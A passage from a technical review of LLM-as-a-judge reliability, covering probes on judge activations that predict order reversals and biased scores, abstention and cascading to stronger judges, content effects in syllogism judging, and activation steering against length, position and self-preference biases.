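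| 0.50 (random choice) | 30 | 72.0% | 69.5% |
| 0.58 (Llama 70B on JudgeBench) | 41 | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.71 (Qwen 32B on JudgeBench) | 62 | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| 0.85 | 85 | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| 1.00 | 100 | 79.0% | 76.5% |

With an AUROC of 0.58 and a good reviewer, accuracy rises by 3.1 points, but reviewing 100 comparisons at random would raise it by 2 points. The reviewer in the last column is realistic for matters of taste, since two MT-Bench raters agree only about 65% of the time. That reviewer lowers accuracy if the comparisons are chosen at random.

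Reversing the 100 doubtful verdicts instead of reviewing them would lower accuracy to 68.2% if the probe's AUROC were 0.58, and raise accuracy to 72.4% if it were 0.71. A weak probe can therefore be useful for flagging verdicts to review even when using it to overrule the judge would lower accuracy.

Only the probe's ranking of verdicts matters when the evaluator reviews a fixed number of them. If the evaluator instead reviews every verdict whose estimated chance of being right is below a cut-off, such as 75%, calibration matters too. A probe that is too cautious, as on RewardBench, would send too many correct verdicts for review.

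### Predicting a reversal

Shaik and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict would reverse if the pair were shown in the opposite order. The probes need no outside labels, because a second run of the judge with the order swapped supplies them. In the first run, the judge is given the pair in one order and generates brief reasoning, a confidence level and then a verdict. The probe uses the activation just before the verdict.

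For comparison, a baseline fitted without the activations uses the judge's stated confidence, the difference between the two verdict tokens' logits, the difference in answer length, and which answer the judge chose. The table shows the results on 534 pairs from JudgeBench.

| Judge | Verdicts reversed | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.668 | 0.762 |
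| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.508 | 0.621 |

The baseline includes the judge's choice because that choice can help predict a reversal. If a judge favours the first position, its verdicts for the first answer are more likely to reverse. When the researchers compared only pairs with the same choice, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.785 for the probe and 0.660 for the baseline. The probe's lead over the baseline was larger in this comparison for all four judges. Random variation doesn't explain the reversals, since repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge.

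An evaluator could use such a probe to run the second order only for pairs whose verdicts are likely to reverse, which would take less computation than order-averaging every pair. Shaik and colleagues did not test a cut-off or measure how much computation this would save, and they used judges with at most 8 billion parameters.

Judges also make many errors on stable pairs, where the verdict doesn't reverse. The first verdict was right in 47% to 51% of the pairs that reversed, which is about chance, but in only 60% to 69% of the stable pairs. Suppose a judge reverses on 37 of 100 pairs, and is right on 49% of those and 65% of the rest. It makes about 19 errors on the pairs that reverse and 22 on the stable ones, so even a perfect predictor of reversals would miss more than half of its errors.

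### Predicting a lowered score

Xu and colleagues used the activations to predict another kind of failure, in which an irrelevant edit lowers an answer's score by at least one point. Their simplest predictor measures how far the activation at each layer lies along directions that separate edited answers from the originals, then combines the measurements in a logistic regression. They trained it for Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks and tested it on three others, which cover social reasoning, social stereotypes and graduate-level science.

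The linear predictor had an AUROC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks, and between 0.80 and 0.83 when a different three were held out. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the text and was asked to predict whether a judge would mark it down, reached about 0.63.

A more complex predictor, made of many decision trees, also used inputs describing the content of the text and how unusual the activation was. It did better than the linear predictor on new questions from the six familiar benchmarks (0.90 against 0.87) but worse on the three new benchmarks (0.75). The researchers conclude that it overfitted to patterns specific to the training subjects.

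The drop in AUROC may be due more to the trees' flexibility than to their extra inputs. When the trees received only the measurements along the bias directions, AUROC still fell by 0.087 between the development data and the full test set, the same drop as with all the inputs.

The test held out benchmarks but not kinds of edit, so it doesn't show that the predictor would detect a bias missing from its training data. Recognising that an edit is present, which reaches an AUROC of 0.97, is much easier than predicting its effect, and part of the 0.82 may come from recognising edits. An evaluator who knows that answers may carry notes about reviewers could delete the notes. The predictor would be more valuable for biases that nobody can remove from the text, such as a preference for a certain tone.

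### Letting the probe abstain

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested abstention with the same probes that predict the better answer. They measured a probe's confidence by how far its probability was from 0.5, and the probe abstained when its confidence was low. They compared this measure with the judge's own margin, the difference in probability between the two verdicts.

To summarise all possible cut-offs, they in effect ranked the comparisons by confidence, computed the accuracy of the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and averaged the results. The first two columns of the table give this average over 50 judges. The last two subtract the accuracy without abstention from it, assuming the results refer to order-averaged verdicts and the layer-readout probe.

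| Benchmark | Verdict | Probe | Verdict's gain from abstaining | Probe's gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.431 | 0.822 | −0.025 | +0.064 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.744 | 0.921 | +0.060 | +0.081 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.876 | 0.939 | +0.061 | +0.071 |
| MT-Bench | 0.780 | 0.823 | +0.083 | +0.084 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.677 | 0.697 | +0.069 | +0.075 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.667 | 0.671 | +0.051 | +0.048 |
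| JudgeBench | 0.567 | 0.555 | +0.022 | +0.015 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.622 | 0.592 | +0.040 | +0.029 |

Most of the difference between the first two columns exists before either method abstains, because the probe makes its own decisions and is right more often. Mukherjee and Sitaram present the difference as evidence that internal confidence is better for abstention, but outside LLMBar the average gain from abstaining is 0.058 for the probe and 0.055 for the verdict. An evaluator who keeps the judge's verdicts and only needs to know which to check could do about as well with the judge's output probabilities.

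The exception is LLMBar, where the judges were slightly less accurate when they were more confident, so using their margin to choose cases for review would pick the wrong ones. The probe's confidence was still useful there.

The probe's reported accuracy is 0.91 to 0.98 when it decides only the quarter of comparisons where it is most confident. That range can't apply to all eight benchmarks, because the probe averages 0.555 on JudgeBench. If its accuracy must be at least 90%, the probe could decide every comparison on RewardBench 2 and 88% of those in the easy part of RewardBench. It could decide none on the hard, subjective benchmarks, so people would have to judge all of those comparisons.

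### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A stronger judge is cheaper than a person and can work well as the second stage. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and its probabilities without any text. Using a cut-off fixed in advance, they accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

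The method adapted to harder data but lost most of its savings. On two new sets of questions where JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the combination sent 74% of the pairs on to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy for about three quarters of the price. The researchers chose each cut-off using 100 local labels and a cautious estimate of accuracy. Choosing the cut-off that looked best on about 100 labels would have carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. The cautious estimate reduced that risk to about 5%.

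JEV's confidence was less reliable for detecting its own errors when style was misleading. Its AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers had the same style and 0.76 when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A second judge may also share the first one's mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

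*SCOPE* (2026) describes a way to choose the cut-off so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a level the user sets. A poor confidence score makes the judge abstain more often, but the guarantee still holds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before the judge abstains. Its experiments exclude the cases where the judge still abstains after the search and don't include human review, so they don't measure the accuracy of the whole process.

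*SCOPE*'s guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones used to set the cut-off. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) studied cases that differ. They had two models judge whether programs were correct, and tried to predict whether each verdict was right. None of the predictors transferred reliably between a benchmark of algorithm puzzles and one of practical programming tasks.

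Changing the programming language did less damage for one of the models. Campos and colleagues copied activations from one run into another until the verdict changed to match, and so found a small set of directions that controls the verdict. They then trained a probe on those directions alone and used the strength of its prediction as a measure of confidence. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the model's output confidence by 0.11 in the original language and 0.09 in a new one. The probe had no consistent advantage for gpt-oss-20b.

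## When validity and plausibility share a direction

An internal readout can correct a judge only if the activations contain a better judgment than the output. If a bias has already distorted the judgment inside the model, a probe may give the same wrong answer. Logic problems are useful for finding such a bias because the right answer doesn't depend on human raters.

### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

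A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever both premises are true. In research on this bias, plausibility means that the conclusion is true in the real world. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give examples in which validity and plausibility come apart:

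- Everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false.
- All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. This argument is invalid, but its conclusion is true.

Replacing "roses" with "cats" shows what is wrong with the second argument. Both premises stay true, but the conclusion becomes "cats are flowers".

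The content effect is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 psychology experiment, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new syllogisms to people and several language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). Both were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

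### Measuring the content effect

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the source of the effect in the activations. They built 1,280 syllogisms by combining the 64 possible pairs of premise types with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each combination appears once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one. Ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered "valid" or "invalid". The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 30% of syllogisms held out for testing.

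| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.92% |
| Invalid argument | 67.50% | 98.04% |

The researchers compute how much plausibility helps on valid arguments and how much implausibility helps on invalid ones, then average the two:

content effect = ½ [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ (0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348

A plausible conclusion makes Qwen2.5-32B about 35 percentage points more likely to answer "valid". The model still responds to logic, since among arguments with plausible conclusions it accepts all the valid ones and only 32.5% of the invalid ones. A bias score of 0 means plausibility has no influence on the verdicts, and 1 means it decides them completely. All ten models showed the bias when they answered directly, with scores from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B.

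### Two overlapping directions

The researchers also gave each model the conclusions alone and asked whether they were true or false. They computed two directions from the activations just before the answer. The validity direction is the average activation before the answer "valid" minus the average before "invalid". The plausibility direction is the average before "true" minus the average before "false".

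The researchers tested the validity direction by adding it when a model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracting it when the model was about to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every verdict in late layers but almost none in early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on answers of "true" and "false".

In the layers where steering worked well, the validity and plausibility directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. For comparison, the researchers also computed directions for telling harmful requests from harmless ones and broader terms from narrower ones. The validity direction had a similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 with one of these and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other.

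When two directions overlap, moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. Suppose the validity direction is (1, 0) and the plausibility direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding five times the plausibility direction moves the activation by (3, 4), which includes 3 units towards "valid".

The experiments agreed with this prediction. In nine of the ten models, steering with the plausibility direction reversed more than 75% of validity verdicts in at least one layer, and the validity direction could also reverse answers about truth. In Qwen3-4B, the effect reached only about 50%.

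Bertolazzi and colleagues then asked whether models with more similar directions were also more biased. They used 57 combinations of model and prompt, some asking for a direct answer and others for step-by-step reasoning. Apart from a small adjustment for each model, the fitted regression is

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 × D

where D is 1 for a direct answer and 0 for step-by-step reasoning. At a similarity of 0.6, it predicts a content effect of 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 after reasoning. The slope is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 1.01, so the relation could be weak or strong. The 57 points also come from only ten models.

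Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing the similarity, so similarity alone can't cause a large bias. This may be because fewer activations were close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" after reasoning than when models answered directly, as the researchers' plots show. Suppose a believable conclusion moves an activation 1 unit towards "valid". An activation 0.5 units on the "invalid" side will cross the boundary, but one 3 units away won't.

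### Directions built from the model's own verdicts

Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the activations by the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct, so the validity direction separates arguments the model labels valid from those it labels invalid. Its overlap with plausibility therefore doesn't show that the activations lack separate information about which arguments are actually valid.

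Grouping arguments by the model's verdict could create some of the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions. In the test results for Qwen2.5-32B, about 67% of the arguments the model classified as valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it classified as invalid. The averages of the two groups therefore differ in plausibility as well as in actual validity.

Suppose the activation contained one number for correct validity and another for plausibility, equally large and separate. With this model's pattern of answers, the difference of averages would be about (0.60, 0.30). Its cosine similarity with the plausibility direction, (0, 1), would be 0.45, close to the reported values, even though the two numbers don't overlap.

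This can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity remained high after step-by-step reasoning, when plausibility hardly affected the answers. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts, so the two directions may also share a general signal of approval. That would explain why each direction can reverse the other task's answers, and why the similarity doesn't fall when the bias does. The task about broader and narrower terms doesn't test this, because neither answer expresses approval. A task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better control.

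The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the bias is in the representation. To find out whether the activations contain a better answer than the stated verdict, an experimenter has to train a probe on correct validity labels and test it on arguments the model misjudges.

### Probes trained on correct validity

Maraia and colleagues trained such probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On English syllogisms, the probes reached about 95% accuracy, although the same models' direct answers were strongly biased. However, the probes could have learned to recognise individual logical forms instead of validity in general, because the dataset uses only 24 forms and a random split leaves examples of the same forms in both the training and the test data.

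Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested linear probes on logical structures missing from the probes' training data. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions, half of them made invalid by a small change in meaning, and the model answered "yes" to all of them. Probes on its activations still identified the correct verdict with a score of 0.96, and they transferred to the new structures.

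In that model, even the difference between the output logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the cut-off was so badly placed that the model always answered "yes". An evaluator could correct much of this error without a probe by moving the cut-off.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports less encouraging results in a setting closer to an AI judge, where reasoning models evaluate written solutions. A probe read the activations at the end of each solution, before the model began its evaluation. The probe had trouble with cases where the model's verdict was wrong, even when trained on such cases. When a solution contained a valid final answer, the model's internal assessment of the reasoning tended to drift towards "valid" as the evaluation went on. A linear probe might therefore offer little improvement for a judge that gives a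 faulty proof high marks because the result is right.

### The task-difference vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by steering. They subtracted the average activation over all the plausibility questions from the average over all the validity questions. The resulting task-difference vector doesn't depend on which answers are correct. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged validity.

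The table compares this method with direct answers and step-by-step reasoning for Qwen2.5-32B. The last two columns, average accuracy and content effect, are the mean of the other two and the difference between them.

| Method | Average accuracy | Content effect | Accuracy when plausibility matches validity | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81.62% | 0.348 | 99.0% | 64.2% |
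| Task-difference vector | 82.21% | 0.072 | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.60% | 0.096 | 99.4% | 89.8% |

The vector nearly removes the content effect but barely improves accuracy, because the model gains about 14 points on cases where plausibility is misleading and loses about 13 on cases where plausibility helps. With step-by-step reasoning, the model keeps slightly more bias but makes far fewer mistakes. A low content effect doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that guesses at random also scores 0.

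For Qwen3-14B, the researchers report that the vector lowered the content effect from 0.213 to 0.043. They also report a steered accuracy of 96.70%, but this is identical to the model's step-by-step accuracy in their main results and may be a copying error. The Qwen2.5-32B results are safer evidence of the effect on accuracy.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated for both models, because the researchers chose the layer by comparing results at every layer. Their explanation that the vector works by separating validity from plausibility is also open to question. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between activations unchanged, so it can't separate the two at that layer. The effect must arise in later layers, which may respond to the vector as a stronger signal that the task is about validity.

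### Step-by-step reasoning as a remedy

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which had little bias to begin with. Every model reached at least 89% accuracy.

Maraia and colleagues are more pessimistic about this method. They use bias-penalised accuracy, which multiplies accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between the matching and conflicting cases. For example, if accuracy is 90% and the gap is 0.20, the result is 72%. Averaged over six models, bias-penalised accuracy was 58.1% for direct answers, 72.0% for step-by-step reasoning and 97.0% for their own steering method.

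In one of their examples, a model has to judge whether "no birds are cows" follows from two premises: all cows are mammals, and some mammals are not birds. It doesn't, because the premises leave open the possibility that some birds are cows. The model declares the argument valid, reasoning that a bird is not a mammal, which is true but isn't one of the premises. Writing out the steps gives the model another opportunity to use its knowledge of the world.

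The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and reasoning helped all three models in both experiments. On the bias-penalised scale, Maraia and colleagues measured gains of 7 to 31 points, and Bertolazzi and colleagues measured gains of about 19 to 32. Maraia and colleagues' average is low partly because they included Mistral-7B, which improved only from 30.2% to 34.3%. Their prompt also told models to finish within a few sentences, which may have limited the benefit of reasoning.

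Reasoning did not make GPT-4.1 a less biased judge in Xu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because judging differs from solving a syllogism. A model can solve a syllogism by following a procedure instead of relying on its first impression, but there is no such procedure for scoring the overall quality of an essay.

### Steering from correct and biased answers

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers built a vector by taking the average activation before correct answers and subtracting the average before wrong answers affected by plausibility. This requires knowing which answers are correct. They computed the vector on 2,400 syllogisms and tested it on another 2,400.

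Adding a fixed multiple of the vector helped six of the eight models. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 58.17% to 73.56%, and the content effect fell from 44.04 to 6.35 on a scale of 0 to 100. In Gemma 2 9B, the content effect fell from 8.46 to 1.92, but accuracy also fell, from 85.00% to 83.27%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead lowered accuracy in six of the eight models.

These content effects aren't comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues, because Valentino and colleagues also count the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A judge that calls every argument valid would score 0 on Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure, since plausibility doesn't affect its verdicts, but at least 50 out of 100 on Valentino and colleagues' measure. Part of the reported improvement may therefore come from correcting a general preference for one answer.

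The fixed vector failed on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. In general, subtracting it made models more accurate on valid arguments, and adding it made them more accurate on invalid ones. Using one setting for all arguments could therefore improve accuracy on one kind and reduce it on the other. To solve this, the researchers chose the sign separately for each argument.

The first version, CAST, compares the new activation with a typical activation for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. The second, K-CAST, stores the activations of the training arguments with their correct labels and finds those most similar to the new one. If most of these come from valid arguments, it subtracts the vector to favour the answer "valid". Otherwise it adds the vector.

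| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy | Qwen 2.5 3B, content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.79% | 17.50 | 85.29% | 7.12 |
| CAST | 81.04% | 15.74 | 85.86% | 4.42 |
| K-CAST | 92.60% | 4.04 | 85.28% | 5.19 |

K-CAST is in effect a probe that overrides the verdict. It uses the neighbours' labels to estimate whether an argument is valid, then steers the model toward that answer. The gain of almost 15 points on Llama 3.2 3B is therefore evidence that the model's activations contain information about validity that its direct answers don't reflect. As with the probes on 24 logical forms, the neighbours may share the new argument's form, so the method might do worse on unfamiliar forms. Comparing K-CAST's accuracy with that of the neighbours' majority label alone would show whether the steering adds anything.

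Maraia and colleagues' method also depends on correct labels. They train a small neural network to convert the activation for an ordinary syllogism into one for an abstract version, such as "all A are B", with the same validity. They then blend the result into the model's activations. On ordinary syllogisms, the steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate, in relative terms, than the unsteered models were on abstract ones. Removing the content is unlikely to explain this gain on its own. The researchers attribute it to reduced noise, but the network may also have learned from its labels to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

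### Side effects and an outside check

Valentino and colleagues tested the fixed vector for side effects on three models. Perplexity on ordinary English text rose by 2% to 9%, most in Gemma 2 9B. On ProntoQA, a set of deduction problems with several premises, steering raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered Gemma's from 62.2% to 52.2%. Gemma also lost 6.4 points on a test of whether models can tell strict logical inferences from factually acceptable ones.

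Maraia and colleagues' steering reduced performance more on subjects such as geography and biology than on abstract algebra and formal logic. This is unsurprising, since factual questions depend on their content, which the method suppresses. Both teams' results suggest using the steering only for logic problems, which requires identifying them in advance.

For syllogisms, an evaluator can use a logic program instead of reading the activations. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translates each statement into formal logic, then a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that needs fewer formal checks, because several models judge the argument first and the check settles only the cases where they disagree. The prover tests logical form, not whether roses are in fact flowers, so a believable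 conclusion can't influence it, although the language model could still mistranslate a statement. This approach works only where someone can state the criterion for a correct answer in formal logic, which excludes most comparisons people give to AI judges.

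## Steering the judge's activations

Steering changes the judge's verdict by altering its activations while it runs, whereas a probe only gives the evaluator a second judgment alongside that verdict. Steering with the task-difference vector changed verdicts on syllogisms. To do the same for a surface feature, such as a note about bad reviews, the experimenter first has to find the direction in which the feature moves the activations.

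### From matched pairs to a direction

Xu and colleagues used their pairs of original and edited answers. For each feature, they kept only the pairs in which the edit had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, since the other pairs showed little bias to explain. They subtracted the original answer's activation from the edited one's and summarised the differences as a single direction v of length 1. Steering then replaces the activation h at one layer with

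h′ = h + αv

A positive strength α adds the bias, and a negative one removes it.

Suppose three pairs give the differences (−2, 4), (−3, 3) and (−4, 5). Their average is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (−0.6, 0.8). For a new answer that carries a note about bad reviews, the judge's activation is (2, 6). If the judge's score is the activation's first number plus 2, the answer scores 4. Steering with α = −5 gives (2, 6) − 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (5, 2), and the score rises to 7.

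The same steering also raises the score of an answer without a note. If the original answer's activation is (5, 2), steering moves it to (8, −2) and raises its score from 7 to 10, so the note still lowers the score by three points. A fixed shift therefore makes this judge fairer only if the evaluator knows which answers to apply it to.

Deleting the component along v avoids this problem:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

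This turns both (2, 6) and (5, 2) into (4.16, 3.12), so the two answers get the same score. But it also deletes any real difference in quality that lies along v.

In a real judge, one direction captures only part of the effect. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the main component accounts for 39% to 47% of the variance in the differences between original and edited activations, depending on the feature, and the first five account for 84% to 89%. The direction also depends on the method used to find it. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of summarising the differences and three classifiers that separate original from edited activations. Directions found by the same type of method had cosine similarities of at least 0.91, but similarities between the two types were only 0.55 to 0.65.

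### Choosing the layer and the strength

Xu and colleagues steered at layers where original and edited answers were easy to separate, mostly in the second half of the network. They then looked for the strongest effect that met two conditions:

- At least 93% of the judge's outputs are valid scores from 1 to 10.
- The steered scores rank the answers about as the unsteered ones do. The rank correlation has to be at least as high as after a comparable edit to the text.

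The second condition rules out a judge that gives every answer a 5, which would be unbiased but useless. The search doubles α until one condition fails, then narrows down the limit, which takes about 100 runs of the judge.

The best steering strengths (α) ranged from 2.19 to 75.75, so a setting that works for one feature may be far too weak or too strong for another. As α grew, the rankings usually deteriorated while the judge was still producing valid scores, so checking only the output format would have missed this.

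### Steering in both directions

Xu and colleagues first added the bias directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations for unaltered answers. The table shows how far the distribution of scores moved, in points. If every score fell by one point, the figure would be 1. The last two columns use the same strength as the second column but replace the bias directions with those of other features or with random directions.

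| Feature | Real edit to the text | Its own direction | Other features' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Extremist author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| "Raw AI output" note | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues write that random directions had effects at least ten times smaller. Their figures support this only for bad reviews, where the ratio is 11. For the other five directions they tested, including shorter wording and the note about careful revision, the ratio is between about 6 and 9.5. The difference is still large and shows that the scores don't fall merely because something disturbed the activations.

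A random direction is a weak control, though, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it is almost at right angles to any given direction, including any that the last layers convert into a score. A direction that only represented "low score" would also have more effect than a random one. The swapped directions test for this. A feature's own direction had two to two and a half times the effect of a swapped one, which in turn had about three to four and a half times the effect of a random one. The features therefore seem to have partly shared and partly distinct effects on the activations.

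Some of the shared part may just reflect the lower score. The researchers built the directions only from pairs whose scores had changed, and the results in the second column come from the last two layers, just before the judge outputs a score. A stricter control would use a direction built from good and bad answers with the same difference in score.

The second test subtracted the directions from the judge's activations on edited answers whose scores had fallen by at least two points. The table shows how much of the score shift this removed. For the held-out answers, the researchers estimated the direction on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The stricter condition requires a rank correlation of at least 0.85. The last column shows the result of having a language model rewrite the text to neutralise the cue.

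| Feature | Same answers | Held-out answers | Stricter ranking condition | Rewriting the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 62% | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Bad reviews | 61% | 51% | 38% | 9% |
| "Raw AI output" note | 52% | 45% | 45% | 15% |

Steering did much better than rewriting, but an evaluator who recognises a note can delete it and recover the original answer exactly. The test also counts a score as corrected when it returns to the judge's score for the unaltered answer, even though that score may have been wrong.

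Xu and colleagues present steering as a causal test, not a remedy. They conclude that the directions are sufficient to change scores, but they don't claim that the judge normally relies on them. This caution is justified because, at the strengths they used, steering moved the scores about twice as far as the real edits did.

### How early an edit can change the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram measured where in the network an intervention can begin to change a verdict. They ran each comparison in both orders and copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other, one layer at a time. If a judge prefers answer A, its verdict is "1" when A comes first and "2" when A comes second. Copying the second run's activation into the first should therefore turn "1" into "2" if the activation already contains what decides the verdict.

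In the median judge, the edit first worked for most comparisons at 0.58 of the network's depth, or about layer 23 of 40. A layer readout first matched the final verdict at 0.91, or about layer 36. The edit worked at an earlier layer than the readout in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The middle layers apparently hold the decision in a form that later layers can use but that the output head can't yet convert into a verdict.

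The figure of 0.58 is approximate, because the researchers tested only ten depths and used 8 to 12 comparisons for each judge. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed much later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth, so a layer that works for steering pairwise verdicts may be too early for steering rubric scores.

### Position heads and the length direction

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the components responsible for position bias. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, measures how much each component adds directly to the verdict tokens' logits. It can miss an attention head that records which answer came first if later layers turn that information into a preference. Removing each component in turn and rerunning the judge is slower but captures these indirect effects.

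About 82% of the bias effect was indirect. Attribution and removal results often differed on which components mattered, with a correlation of only 0.31 across the 41 judges. Attribution was highest around layer 30, but removals had the most effect around layer 18, so someone relying on attribution would probably have edited the wrong part of the network.

Removing the few heads with the largest effects reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. The heads transferred between benchmarks better than the same researchers' probes did, perhaps because position means the same thing in every dataset. Order-averaging is still simpler, but it requires a second run, which removing heads could avoid.

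To reduce length bias, they trained a linear probe to predict answer length and deleted the probe's direction from the residual stream. On their measure, length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, which is a slight preference for shorter answers. The judges' agreement with human labels did not change.

### Why less bias need not mean more accuracy

Whether removing a bias improves accuracy depends partly on how often the bias favours the right answer. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of comparisons where the longer answer is better and 45% of those where the shorter one is better, and an edit that removes its length bias makes it right in 72% of both. The edit improves overall accuracy only if the longer answer is better in fewer than 60% of comparisons.

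| Comparisons where the longer answer is better | Right before the edit | Right after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 54 | 72 |
| 60 of 100 | 72 | 72 |
| 80 of 100 | 81 | 72 |

The edit removes the same bias in all three rows, but it helps in the first, makes no difference in the second, and hurts in the third. The first row resembles the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the shorter answer is usually better.

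Deleting a length direction, like correcting a probe by regression, can also remove useful information, such as how completely an answer covers the question. Even a perfectly targeted edit can't make the verdict reflect a judgment of quality that later layers don't use.

Removing one bias can also expose another. On LLMBar, order-averaging lowered accuracy because position bias had partly hidden the judges' preference for longer answers. An evaluator should therefore measure accuracy on labelled comparisons after every edit, even when the bias score falls to zero.

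### Steering against self-preference

Self-preference is harder to target than length because the judge's own answer is sometimes better. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on the same pairs, and the majority served as the correct answer. This gave three groups of verdicts:

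- **Illegitimate self-preference:** Llama chose its own summary, but the majority preferred GPT-3.5's.
- **Legitimate self-preference:** Llama and the majority both preferred Llama's summary.
- **Agreement on the other model:** both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. In the first, they subtracted the average activation for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones. In the second, they started from biased cases and adjusted a vector until adding it made the judge choose the other summary. They made each kind with prompts that named the summaries' authors and with prompts that hid them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed. An ideal method would score 100%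 in the first column and 0% in the other two.

| Method | Illegitimate self-preference | Legitimate self-preference | Agreement on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Difference of averages, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

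Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, but they also reversed many correct ones. Suppose 100 verdicts include 20 cases of illegitimate self-preference and 40 of each of the two correct kinds, so 80 are right. The optimised vector with hidden authors would correct about 19 of the wrong verdicts and reverse about 39 of the right ones, leaving about 61 right. DPO would correct about 10 and reverse about 8, leaving about 82 right.

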